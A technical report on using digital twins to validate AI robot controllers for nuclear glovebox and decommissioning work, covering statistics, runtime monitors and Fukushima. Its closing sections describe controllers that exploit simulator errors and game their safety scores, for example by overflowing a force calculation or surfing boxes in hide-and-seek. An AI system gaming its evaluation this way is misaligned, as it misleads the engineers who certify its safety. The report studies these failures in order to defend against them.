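| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the twin | 84 | 6 |
| Fails in the twin | 1 | 9 |

Six pairs succeed only in the twin and one succeeds only in reality, so the correction is (1 − 6)/100, or −5 percentage points. The estimated real success rate is 85%.

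To find the uncertainty, count the difference as −1 in six pairs, +1 in one pair and 0 in the other 93. The variance of the differences is 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0675 / 100) ≈ 5 points

The chance variation in the 10,000 twin runs adds very little to this. Without the twin, the same 100 real trials would also give 85%, but the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 7 points

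Without the twin, the developer would need about 186 real trials to reduce the margin to 5 points, so the twin has saved about 86. This saving is useful because real trials are the bottleneck. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, calculates that reporting one success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 real trials in the worst case.

The correction works even if the twin is badly biased. If the twin succeeded in 99% of both the paired and the extra runs, the average difference would be −14 points, and the estimate would still be 85%. Running the twin a million times instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 pairs.

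### When the twin is worth using

The twin helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do. If the twin's results and the real ones are equally variable, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the differences is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5. In the example, ρ is about 0.7. If it were 0.3, adding the twin would make the estimate less precise than using the real trials alone.

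This correlation depends on how well the twin predicts which scenarios one controller will succeed in. Most of the experiments with robot arms and navigation measured a different correlation, which compared the average scores of several controllers. A twin could rank five controllers correctly and still be useless for this purpose if each one fails in different scenarios in reality than in the twin.

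Control variates are a refinement that gives less weight to a less informative twin. The developer multiplies every twin result by a number β:

estimate = average of (real result − β × twin result) over the pairs + β × average of the extra twin runs

Setting β to 1 gives essentially the same estimate as before, and setting it to 0 ignores the twin. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β, n pairs and k extra twin runs, the variance of the estimate is

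(σ² / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where σ² is now the variance of the real results. With plenty of twin runs, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by about 9%, a correlation of 0.7 by 49%, and a correlation of 0.95 by 90%. Even a useless twin does no harm, because the best β is then 0. In practice, developers have to estimate β from the data, and this turns out to matter.

### Savings in real trials

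In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a real robot arm, in a method they call SureSim. The arm had to pick up objects from a set of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The team generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and drew extra simulated objects from a library of over 2,100.

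The experiments used two controllers, one that had learned to pick up only a tomato and a version of the vision-language-action model π0 fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials. The table shows how many fewer real trials the method needed than an equally precise estimate based on real trials alone.

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
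|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings are smaller than the variances suggest. For the tomato controller, the variance of the differences is about half that of the real scores, so the simple formula would predict a saving of nearly half. Badithela and colleagues used a stricter interval, which is guaranteed to contain the true average with the stated probability even when the sample is small. That guarantee uses up part of the twin's benefit, but it is probably worth having in a safety case.

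The last row is the most relevant to hazardous work. Without the hardest starting position, the real arm scored 0.98 on average, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The few failures depended on details the simulator did not capture. A robot ready for a glovebox should be at least this reliable, so developers should expect the smallest savings when testing the controllers they most want to approve.

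To improve the correlation, the team used the same random seeds in simulation as on the real robot. They also replaced each simulated run with the average of 20, started from slightly different positions within a two-centimetre square, because a single run depends too much on chance. A glovebox developer could easily do the same, since it requires no extra real trials.

The method also assumes that the paired scenarios and the extra ones come from the same distribution. In this experiment, one set of objects came from physical toys and the other from an online library. The simulated π0 scored 0.82 on average with the first set and 0.77 with the second. If the gap reflects a real difference between the objects rather than chance, it makes the estimate almost five points too low. The estimate could just as easily be too high, as it probably would be if a glovebox developer paired trials on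 old, dented cans and filled the rest of the twin with new ones.

Luo and colleagues, at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, report a much larger saving in real samples, and also a failure. They estimated the average distance from a self-driving car at a junction to the nearest other vehicle. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real samples. The correlation was 0.995, probably so high because the simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so the recording already determines much of where the other vehicles are.

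Their other experiment measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. The team then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. With that correlation, 145 pairs of simulated and real runs are as good as 200 real runs alone. But training the model took another 50 pairs, so the total was 195, only about five fewer than 200. The technique is more useful when developers already have paired data from similar tasks to train on.

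Badithela and colleagues object that control variates can give intervals that are too narrow in small samples. The method estimates β and the variance from the same few pairs, and nothing guarantees that the estimated variance is large enough. In their tests on artificial data with a known average, the control-variate intervals missed that average more often than they should have once the amount of simulated data grew, but Badithela and colleagues' own intervals did not. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using the same pairs twice introduces a very small bias, and suggest estimating β from separate data if necessary. The choice may not matter much with hundreds of pairs, but with 60, the guaranteed intervals from Badithela and colleagues are the safer basis for a claim.

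A developer who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every real trial, and stops as soon as it looks good enough, will be wrong more often than the stated confidence level suggests. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator results with intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks them. This could save real trials by letting the developer stop early when the results are clear. The paper gives only synthetic examples, so we do not know how many trials the method would save on a real robot.

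### Why 100 pairs reveal little about rare failures

All of these corrections estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues state that rare, extreme results need separate treatment. For example, a safety limit might allow the robot to breach the containment in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the twin has one breach in 10,000 runs, and all 100 paired trials end safely in both the twin and reality, the average difference is 0 and the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The variance of the differences is also 0, so the simple formula gives a margin of error of only 2 in 10,000, all of it from the twin runs.

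That margin is far too small. If no false-safe results occur in 100 pairs, the false-safe rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, so the real robot might breach the containment in 300 of 10,000 tasks. The formula treats a lack of information as perfect agreement. The guaranteed intervals avoid this error, but they are too wide to support the claim.

To show that the false-safe rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 pairs without a false-safe result. Testing without a twin would take the same number of real trials, so the twin no longer saves any.

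Limiting the gap between twin and robot at each step also requires many comparisons. If a task has 100 steps and no more than 1 task in 10,000 may exceed the limit, each step can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The developer would need about 3 million comparisons, which at ten seconds each would take almost a year of continuous running. This is more than strictly necessary, because exceeding the limit does not always cause an accident, but the theorem does not show how often it does.

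Developers can learn more from 100 real trials by concentrating them where the gap between twin and robot is larger, which Badithela and colleagues suggest as future work. Suppose loose cable appears in 1% of tasks, and the developer uses all 100 real trials, each paired with a twin run, on tasks with cable. If no pair gives a false-safe result, such results occur in at most 3% of cable tasks, or 3 in 10,000 of all tasks. With randomly chosen tasks, the developer would need about 10,000 pairs to include 100 with cable. But the other 99% of tasks remain untested. For those, the developer needs either tens of thousands of real trials or a reason to expect safety that does not depend on the controller, such as the arm being too weak to crack the wall.

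## Twins that run alongside the working robot

Tests before deployment cannot rule out rare failures, but a twin that keeps running while the robot works may catch some of them before they do damage. In that role it is part of a runtime monitor, a separate system that watches the robot and can stop or limit it. The twin also keeps producing evidence, because engineers can compare its predictions with what happened in each task. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *LongOps project report 2025* (2025) covers both roles, describing virtual models for planning, training operators, rehearsing and monitoring real operations, and collecting data for later plans.

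### The comparator

The simplest monitor of this kind is a comparator, in which software subtracts the twin's predicted sensor readings from the actual ones:

r(t) = observed reading − predicted reading

If this difference, called the residual, stays above a threshold for long enough, the comparator puts the robot into a safe state. *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a teaching laboratory, where the platform sends the same joint commands to a simulated robot and a physical one and monitors the tracking error.

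Motor torque, the turning force at a joint, is useful to compare because it changes when the arm touches something, even if no camera can see the object. Suppose a comparator checks the elbow torque against the twin's prediction ten times a second. In normal work, the difference, called the residual, varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre. Then the arm's protective sleeve snags on a fitting, which adds 3 newton-metres for one second. The comparator stops the arm after three readings in a row above the threshold.

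| Threshold | False alarms | Snags missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 newton-metres | About 26 per eight-hour shift | 2% |
| 3 newton-metres | About one in 180 shifts | 49% |
| 4 newton-metres | Practically none | 97% |

The lowest threshold would stop the arm needlessly about every 20 minutes, and operators would soon want to switch the comparator off. The comparator would be almost useless against snags at the highest threshold.

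Averaging the residual gives a better trade-off between false alarms and missed snags. If the comparator stops the arm when the average residual over the last second exceeds 1.8 newton-metres, it raises fewer than one false alarm in 250 shifts and misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 snags. Random errors mostly cancel out over ten readings, but the drag from the sleeve does not.

A twin's errors are often systematic. Malik, an engineer at Oakland University, notes that simulations used to design industrial robot systems tend to be inaccurate in joint positions, trajectories and timing. If the predicted torque is wrong by up to 1 newton-metre in either direction throughout some movements, engineers have to raise the threshold for the average to 2.8 newton-metres to avoid extra false alarms. If the twin's error then hides part of the drag during a snag, the average residual is only 2 newton-metres,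 and the comparator misses about 99% of such snags. Better averaging cannot remove a systematic error, so the comparator's sensitivity depends on the twin's accuracy.

A comparator is also too slow for some accidents. In the earlier example, where a 5-kilogram arm hits a stiff wall at 10 centimetres a second, the force peaks about 3.5 milliseconds after contact. A comparator that takes ten readings a second would react after the wall had cracked. Comparators are better suited to problems that develop more slowly, such as a snag, a worn joint or a container that is heavier than expected.

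The developer also has to choose the safe state carefully. A glovebox arm should usually stop with its brakes on and its gripper closed, because an open gripper would drop the sample. But stopping may be the wrong response if the arm has just brought two pieces of fissile material close together. Lopez Pulgarin, Hopper and colleagues (2025), in *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning*, give "do not get stuck" as a rule of thumb, since a robot that nobody can retrieve becomes more waste. The developer therefore has to plan how a person will back the arm out after each kind of stop.

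### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

A look-ahead check can prevent some accidents that a comparator would detect too late. It works as follows:

1. Software copies the latest measured positions of the arm and the objects into the twin.
2. The twin runs the proposed movement, followed by a full stop, faster than real time.
3. Software compares the predicted clearances, speeds and forces with their limits.
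4. If the movement passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the system rejects it, slows it down or shortens it.

Including the stop in the second step ensures that the robot always has a checked way to halt if the next check arrives late.

Several projects have used versions of this idea with human operators. In the CENTAURO project, which developed a disaster-response robot, operators could redirect their commands to a simulated robot while the real one stood by and kept sending updates. With *IMMERTWIN*, a user in virtual reality grabs the gripper of a virtual arm and moves it to a new position. Software plans a path that avoids collisions, the real arm follows the virtual one, and the real arm's position updates the virtual scene. Nuclear Engineering International's *simulators and waste handling* describes a slower version at Sellafield, where engineers test new paths in a simulator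 of a waste silo's equipment and then transfer the best settings to the robot's controller. The delay allows a thorough check but also gives the real workplace more time to change.

A look-ahead check is easier when the AI controller outputs a chunk of movement at a time, because the twin has a set movement to simulate. A controller that corrects itself after every camera image is harder to check, because the twin must also run the controller and feed it simulated images. Any difference between those images and real ones can make the prediction wrong.

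Delay weakens the check because the scene may change after the measurements. If an object can move at speed v, the measurements are t seconds old by the end of the movement, and the twin's positions are wrong by up to e, the movement is sure to avoid the object only if the predicted clearance is at least

e + v × t

Suppose e is 1 centimetre, sending the measurements and the decision takes 0.15 seconds, and the twin runs ten times faster than reality. A two-second movement takes 0.2 seconds to simulate, so the measurements are 2.35 seconds old when the arm finishes moving. If a can might roll at 10 centimetres a second, the arm needs a clearance of 24.5 centimetres, which is hardly possible in a crowded box. For a half-second movement, it needs 8 centimetres. If nothing in the box can move by itself, 1 centimetre is enough for either movement.

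Developers can also reduce the delay with edge computing, which processes data near the robot instead of in a distant data centre. *Edge-assisted Collaborative Digital Twin for Safety-Critical Robotics in Industrial IoT* (Das, Uddin and Baidya, 2022) demonstrates a twin of a real Franka arm that avoids moving obstacles with the help of edge computing. Keeping the twin and the robot synchronised is still difficult, and HAW Hamburg's *Towards Robust and Adaptive Decision-Making in Autonomous Robots* treats this as a problem to understand before building a predictive twin.

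*RoboTwin* (Yelchuri, Singh and colleagues, 2025) handles delay differently, in remote surgery. It gives the surgeon a local twin of the patient's side that responds almost immediately, and uses a second twin to protect against the surgeon's mistakes. The local twin makes control easier, but the distant robot still acts after the surgeon sees the twin respond. If the patient moves in the meantime, the surgeon has been working from an outdated view.

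Checking clearance helps little when the robot is supposed to touch something. To check a lift, the twin has to predict friction and force, usually less accurately than it predicts distance. As in tests before deployment, the developer can simulate the same lift with several friction values and accept it only if every run succeeds. On a single computer, the extra runs take longer, so the measurements they rely on are older by the time the check finishes. The developer therefore needs either more computers or a slower robot.

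### RAICo's system for human operators

RAICo's Digital Twin in-the-loop system applies similar ideas to a human operator's commands. Salivio reported in September 2026 that RAICo had developed it with TOIA, a specialist in simulation and robotic control. The software estimates what the operator is trying to do and adjusts the commands where needed. It can stop an arm from getting too close to a wall, or keep the gripper closed if the operator tries to release an item at the wrong moment.

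Three organisations are exploring the technology for different purposes:

- AWE Nuclear Security Technologies is interested in the safety features, which might let it use robots without relying on a small pool of specialist operators.
- The UK Atomic Energy Authority is looking at more precise control of a six-axis robot at its Materials Research Facility, including guidance for the operator, simulated views and failsafes.
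- Nuclear Restoration Services is considering it for training, because the same control software can run behind a simulator and a real robot.

This system mediates human control and does not test an autonomous AI. Salivio gives no error rates or trial results, and the claim that the system dramatically reduces the training operators need comes from a senior member of RAICo's project team. UKAEA's page on the collaboration, *RAICo*, describes remotely operated gloveboxes for sorting simulated waste at its centre in Whitehaven. The centre would be a good place to measure how often the system prevents errors and how often it causes them.

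Experienced operators may notice and correct the software when it misreads their intentions, but operators with less training are less likely to notice. Results with people would not transfer directly to an AI controller. A rule about distance from the wall could work for either, but software that infers intentions from human hand movements may misinterpret commands from a neural network. The controller may also respond badly when an intervention stops the arm from following its commands, unless developers included such interventions in its training.

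Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues describe several levels of assistance for operators. The simplest restricts the arm to one axis or plane. Higher levels add automatic collision avoidance, then programmed actions such as picking up a tool, and finally shared control between the operator and the software. The researchers expect these features to improve safety and performance, but warn that the added complexity makes the whole system harder to validate.

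Some live models do not control the robot. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) describes a room at the Whitehaven centre where up to ten people can walk through a digital version of a facility, with live images from robots on site. An error in this model can mislead planners but cannot directly move a robot's arm.

### A safety controller for a welding cell

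Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues (2021), at the universities of York and Sheffield, give a more detailed example from manufacturing in *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics*. They modelled a welding cell at a British factory where a collaborative robot, or cobot, works close to people without a cage. A person puts parts on a shared table, and the robot takes them to a spot welder and brings them back. A light barrier at the table and a laser scanner at the welder detect anyone who comes too close.

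The cell's safety controller is conventional software, separate from the program that moves the robot. When it detects a hazard, it switches the robot and the welder to a safer mode or task, for example by limiting the robot's force or interrupting a weld. It lets normal work resume when the person has left. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu, Douthwaite and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for generating, verifying and testing such controllers. The method uses probabilistic model checking, in which software works through the possible sequences of events in a simplified model and calculates how likely the unsafe ones are.

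That calculation covers a simplified model, so the team tested whether the generated program behaved as intended in a detailed simulation of the cell. They ran 100 tests of 30 seconds each, randomly varying how long a simulated person waited at five points on a route. Software checked every recording against rules such as "if this hazard occurs, the controller later deals with it", and found no violations. The tests covered every state of each sensor, and the person interrupted the robot at every stage of its work.

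The whole set of tests took less than two hours on a laptop and helped the team find and fix problems in the controller. The tests are less useful as evidence for the safety case's claim that "operator harm is highly unlikely". Even if the runs were independent, 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The result also assumes that only one person uses the cell, although the team did look at some cases with two people, which the controller's design did not allow for.

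These tests ran entirely in simulation because Covid restrictions kept the team away from the physical equipment. They therefore provide no paired trials and do not show that the controller works in the real cell. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of synthesis to a mobile robot deployed beside a person in a prototype manufacturing cell. That setup is closer to real use, but it involves a different robot, so the results cannot validate the welding twin.

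The framework can also run while the real machines operate. Each machine in the twin can be purely simulated, receive data from its real counterpart, or exchange data with it. Engineers can therefore gradually replace simulated machines with real ones as their confidence grows.

However, a twin running alongside the real robot loses one advantage of simulation. In a simulated test, the software has the person's exact position, even in the laser scanner's blind spots, so it can check whether the safety controller failed to react. In the real cell, a twin that relies on the same scanner can't detect a person in those blind spots.

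### Errors that the twin and the controller share

The main objection to using a twin as a monitor is that it can share the AI controller's sensor errors. If both rely on a camera that misses a can, the controller proposes a path through the can, and the look-ahead check passes it because the twin shows empty space there.

A twin and the controller it checks can also share errors. If developers trained the controller in the same twin, the check will pass any trick that works only in the twin, such as picking up cans by the rim. A friction correction learned from the same recordings as the controller has the same gaps in its data. Developers may also have built the twin and the controller's training scenes from the same drawings. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues report that records of old nuclear facilities are commonly incomplete or out of date, so a pipe that nobody drew may be missing from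 both.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous movement in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the check misses 10% of them. If the misses are unrelated to the controller's errors, a dangerous movement gets through in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Now suppose that 30% of the dangerous movements happen because the shared camera misses an object. The check misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so the share that gets through is

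0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

or 3.7 in 10,000 tasks. Improving the twin's physics until it misses only 1% of the others reduces this to about 3.1 in 10,000. A second camera that sees 90% of the missing objects would reduce the original figure to about 1.3 in 10,000, even with no improvement in the physics.

Developers can answer this objection by designing independence into the monitor. They can give the twin its own sensors, scan the box instead of trusting the drawings, and calibrate the twin on recordings that the controller never used. *Language-Driven Engineering An Interdisciplinary Software Development Paradigm* (2024) suggests using external cameras to measure whether a cobot actually reaches its intended positions, since each real machine deviates slightly from the standard model. Comparing torque also helps, because the motors have to push harder when the arm hits a can, even if the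 camera missed it.

None of this makes the monitor fully independent. Glare on one window can make two cameras fail together, and a torque comparison detects the can only after contact. The most dependable protection against shared errors is therefore a limit that needs no twin and no AI, such as a motor too weak to crack the wall or a switch that cuts the power above a set speed. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* recommends a similar separation for robots that use generative AI. The model can adapt and predict, but deterministic controls and runtime filters enforce the hard limits even when its output is wrong.

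A twin is still useful with such limits in place, because it can detect errors that they allow. For example, a motor too weak to crack the wall can still pull a sleeve until it tears. The robot should stop if the twin crashes or stops receiving data, and that rule should also be built into a simple device outside the twin.

### From operating records to a new validation

A robot that performs 50 tasks a day produces 1,000 records in 20 working days. Each record contains the commands, the twin's predictions and the actual readings. Because the records come from the real arm in the active glovebox, they provide validation data that a developer could hardly obtain before deployment.

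Suppose the average residual at the elbow rises from 0.1 newton-metres in January to 0.9 in June, without the residual ever reaching the comparator's threshold. If the cause is a failing bearing and engineers simply increase the friction in the twin until the residual returns to zero, the comparator will treat the failing bearing as normal. Automatic recalibration could have the same effect gradually. Engineers should find the cause before adjusting the twin, and keep a frozen copy of the approved twin so that slow changes remain visible.

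If the cause turns out to be harmless wear, they can recalibrate the twin on records from some days and validate it on records from others. They also have to rerun the safety scenarios, because the original results were for an arm with less friction. The comparator's thresholds and the look-ahead check's margins may need to change too.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* proposes connecting such records to the safety case. Developers would choose safety performance indicators related to its claims and monitor them while the robot works, using a digital twin to reduce uncertainty. For the glovebox, one claim might be that the twin predicts the elbow torque to within 3 newton-metres in 99% of readings. If the records show this is no longer true, the operator knows which part of the argument has failed and can restrict the robot's work until engineers have corrected that part.

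The robot carries out only the movements that pass the look-ahead check, so engineers can find false-safe results in its operating records but not false alarms. If they want to relax an overcautious check, they can get real data on the rejected movements by running a sample of them on the mock-up, where a collision would damage only a dummy wall.

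## Where evidence from a twin breaks down

Until a robot starts work in the active glovebox, engineers have to validate its twin's predictions in safer conditions than the robot will face there.

### Little data where the hazard is greatest

Developers use a twin because they can run few real trials near the hazard, but this also leaves them little real data for checking the twin under those conditions. They may validate a twin of a glovebox robot arm on a clean bench with new cans, then use it to predict how the arm will handle corroded cans in a dusty glovebox after months of radiation. The bench trials show that the twin is accurate on the bench, but its accuracy in the glovebox needs a separate argument.

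A twin can predict forces correctly and still wrongly show that a run is safe. Suppose the arm presses on the window with 80 newtons, both in the twin and in the mock-up, where a new acrylic pane withstands 100. Radiation gradually makes acrylic brittle, and if the old pane in the real box cracks at 70 newtons, the run is unsafe. Engineers could break panes from disused gloveboxes to measure their loss of strength, but the pane in this box may have received a different dose.

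Developers can approach the hazard in stages, each testing the twin slightly beyond the conditions in which they have already validated it. They can start with a mock-up that reproduces the shapes and movements, then run the finished system with harmless material in an inactive trial before any radioactive material goes in. They can also expose single parts to radiation in a test facility, as Wang and colleagues did with cameras. The robot can then enter the active box gradually. It might begin with an empty gripper at 2 centimetres a second, then lift light objects and later heavy ones, moving to the next stage only if the sensor readings stay within the range that the twin predicted.

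Some things still go unmeasured. Repeating gentle movements does not show how a wall cracks or where the powder goes afterwards. Testing parts separately misses their combined effects, such as those of a worn joint, a stiff sleeve and a noisy camera together. Engineers cannot run an inactive trial in a legacy glovebox that has held contamination for decades, and they cannot simply bring a contaminated arm back to the bench to investigate an odd reading. For these cases, the developer needs either a wide margin or a physical limit that does not depend on the twin.

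### Unrecorded conditions at Fukushima Daiichi

A mock-up contains only what its builders know about. Benkrid, Zahra and Szőke point out in *Digital Twin-Enabled Multi-Robot Systems for Safe and Efficient Nuclear Decommissioning* that the designers of most old nuclear facilities did not plan for dismantling. After an accident, even good drawings may no longer match the building.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan is the extreme case. Three of its reactors melted down in 2011 and left about 880 tonnes of fuel debris, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). In August 2026, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), announced that the bottom of the Unit 3 reactor vessel has a hole up to about 3 metres across. Analysts had reconstructed the hole from footage that a tiny drone recorded in March, and no drawing could have shown its size or shape. TEPCO's *Fukushima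 Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) calls for more information about the interior before full-scale debris retrieval, and the only opening now available is about 14 centimetres wide.

Work at Unit 2 is further along. People operated the equipment there remotely, partly through preprogrammed movements, and no AI controlled it. The problems at Unit 2 therefore illustrate conditions that planners had not modelled, rather than AI failure.

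TEPCO had planned to use a large robotic arm, but tests showed that clearing a route with it would take time, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Preparation Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). TEPCO therefore started with a simpler telescopic device. In August 2024, the crew halted the first attempt because the pipes that push the device into the reactor were in the wrong order. A perfect model of the reactor's interior would not have prevented this, because the mistake happened outside, during preparation. TEPCO has since built a mock-up of the transport and installation work to train its crews.

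The retrieval began on 10 September, according to Japan's industry ministry (METI, 2025). The device's cameras then failed, and TEPCO did not announce that the retrieval had resumed until 28 October (ANS, *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris*, 2024). The device collected one sample in November 2024 and another in April 2025, weighing about 0.9 grams in total, or roughly a billionth of the debris in the three reactors. METI's *Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval at Unit 2 Reactor Building* (2025) describes the first sample as full of voids and likely to fragment. A twin of a gripper needs to include that property, but a sample this small cannot establish whether the rest of the debris crumbles in the same way.

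Workers who remove fuel assemblies from a storage pool at Fukushima trained on nearly identical mock assemblies, according to *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026). This was possible because planners know what the workers are lifting, but nobody can make such a copy of debris they have never seen.

### What the arm's mock-up trials found and missed

The larger arm has been in development since 2017, according to IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026). It is about 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has to pass through an opening with 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. In tests at a mock-up in Naraha, it passed through a full-size copy of the opening, cut obstacles and reached the areas above and below the platform under the reactor. Engineers also practised pulling it out after a motor failure. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear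 Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) records that the combined tests finished in February 2025.

During preparations, engineers found that some parts had deteriorated with age and replaced them. After the telescopic device's cameras failed, TEPCO irradiated the arm's cameras and could not confirm the manufacturer's stated radiation resistance. It switched the most exposed cameras to a model it had used before. That model met its specification, but the specification was below the dose planned for the job, so a second robot will replace the cameras as needed. A twin that relied on the original data sheet would have overestimated how long the cameras would last.

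Other faults appeared later. TEPCO (2026) traced a communications error to water in a connector, then sealed the connector and tested it again. In July, during checks at the plant, the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release. Engineers had replaced that joint's motor unit during maintenance at Naraha, and the replacement had passed tests by itself and after assembly. In its July 2026 report of the same title, TEPCO rules out an electrical fault and concludes that the motor needed replacing. The crew found the problem while the valve to the reactor was still closed, which is a good argument for checking again on site.

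The arm entered the containment vessel on 2 October 2026 after four postponements, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). That day, the crew inserted it about 1.2 metres, washed away deposits with high-pressure water and closed the valve about three hours after opening it (Jiji Press, *福島第１原発２号機を調査＝ロボットアーム、格納容器内に*). The work should take about half a year. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports that TEPCO expects to start removing debris in 2027 and to collect several grams.

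When conditions at a site are unrecorded, a team can survey it first and build the twin from the survey. TEPCO puts clearing a route and collecting 3D data ahead of taking samples. Operators will see the arm's position in a virtual space that includes these data. Räty, Ridao Cabrerizo and colleagues describe a similar plan for a European platform called DORADO in *Digital Twins and Ontology for Robot Assisted Decommissioning Operations*. If a site model is missing or out of date, people or robots remap the area before anyone uses the model to plan work.

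Surveying helps a great deal, but the Unit 2 arm must enter and cut through obstacles before it can complete the survey, so its first movements depend on older and less complete information. A scan also cannot show whether a pipe is loose or how hard the arm can push on it.

A more robust approach is to plan for a failure without having to predict its cause. TEPCO's engineers practised forcing a failed drive backwards with a power tool and folding a stuck joint with the second robot. These methods could work whether a motor fails because of radiation, water or something nobody considered. They do not cover every failure, however. The two published examples are for joint 4 and the drive that moves the arm in and out, while the brake that later jammed was on joint 3. TEPCO also confirmed in tests that if all the arm's cameras failed, operators could withdraw it using the control program and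 the virtual model. The model would then be their only view of the arm's surroundings, and it would not show that an object had moved since the scan.

AI controllers may eventually face such conditions. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a Nikkei report that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium this year on using AI-controlled robots at the Fukushima plant. A programmed movement stays the same when the surroundings differ from the model, but an AI controller may change the movement when it encounters an unfamiliar object, which adds a second source of uncertainty.

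### Choosing the best controller by its twin score

A twin can mislead even under known conditions. The way developers choose a controller can turn a small error in a mostly accurate twin into a large one.

Suppose an error in the twin makes cans too easy to lift by the rim. Of the controllers that a developer's training process produces, 95% grip the body of the can and fail in 2% of tasks, both in the twin and in reality. The other 5% grip the rim and fail in 0.5% of tasks in the twin but 10% in reality. The developer trains several controllers independently, runs each in the twin often enough to measure its failure rate precisely, and deploys the one with the lowest rate.

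| Controllers trained | Chance that the chosen one grips the rim | Average failure rate in the twin | Average failure rate in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 10% |

Training 100 controllers instead of one makes the result in the twin about four times better and the real result about four times worse. Engineers could easily miss this in ordinary validation. If they ran paired trials with five randomly chosen controllers, there would be a 77% chance that none would grip the rim, in which case the twin would appear accurate. Testing new scenarios in the same twin would not reveal the problem either.

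Reinforcement learning makes similar choices throughout training, since it favours whatever raises the score. A developer who trains only one controller may therefore still get one that exploits an error. The robots that slid along simulated walls are one example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an older one, an attempt to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. The program evolved a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's calculation and registered as zero. The simulator therefore showed almost no stress on the aircraft or pilot, when the real force would have been disastrous. If a twin recorded the peak force on a glovebox wall with such a bug, the controller that hit the wall hardest would get the best safety score.

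In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to do things that nobody had intended the simulated physics to allow. Some learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the arena, and others removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls.

Developers can get some protection from a held-out twin, a second twin that they don't use to train or choose the controller. Ideally, another team builds it with a different physics engine and new measurements, so that it shares as few errors as possible with the first. A rim grip that works only because of an error in one twin should then fail in the other.

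Developers have to use the held-out twin sparingly. Suppose that five of the 100 controllers grip the rim, and that each has a 20% chance of also doing well in the held-out twin. If the developer tests only the chosen controller there, the test exposes it four times out of five. If the developer tests all 100 and deploys the best of those that do well in both twins, the probability that at least one rim-gripping controller gets through is

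1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the developer moves down a list of controllers until one passes in the second, held-out twin, that twin has become part of the selection. When the chosen controller fails there, the developer should instead find out why and correct the first twin.

Real trials are still necessary. A controller that fails in 10% of real tasks has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials, so even a short session on the mock-up would probably reveal the rim grip. If the exploited error caused a breach only once in 1,000 tasks, 29 trials would have about a 3% chance of revealing it.

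Developers can also use real trials while searching for a controller. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) argue in *The Transferability Approach* that the controllers that do best in simulation often exploit badly modelled physics. Their method looks for controllers that score well in simulation and seem likely to behave the same way on the real robot, and it uses occasional real trials to update its estimate of that likelihood. About ten trials were enough to find good controllers for each of two robots, one wheeled and one four-legged. The tasks were simple navigation and walking, so a glovebox arm would probably need more trials.

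### Controllers that respond to the look of a simulation

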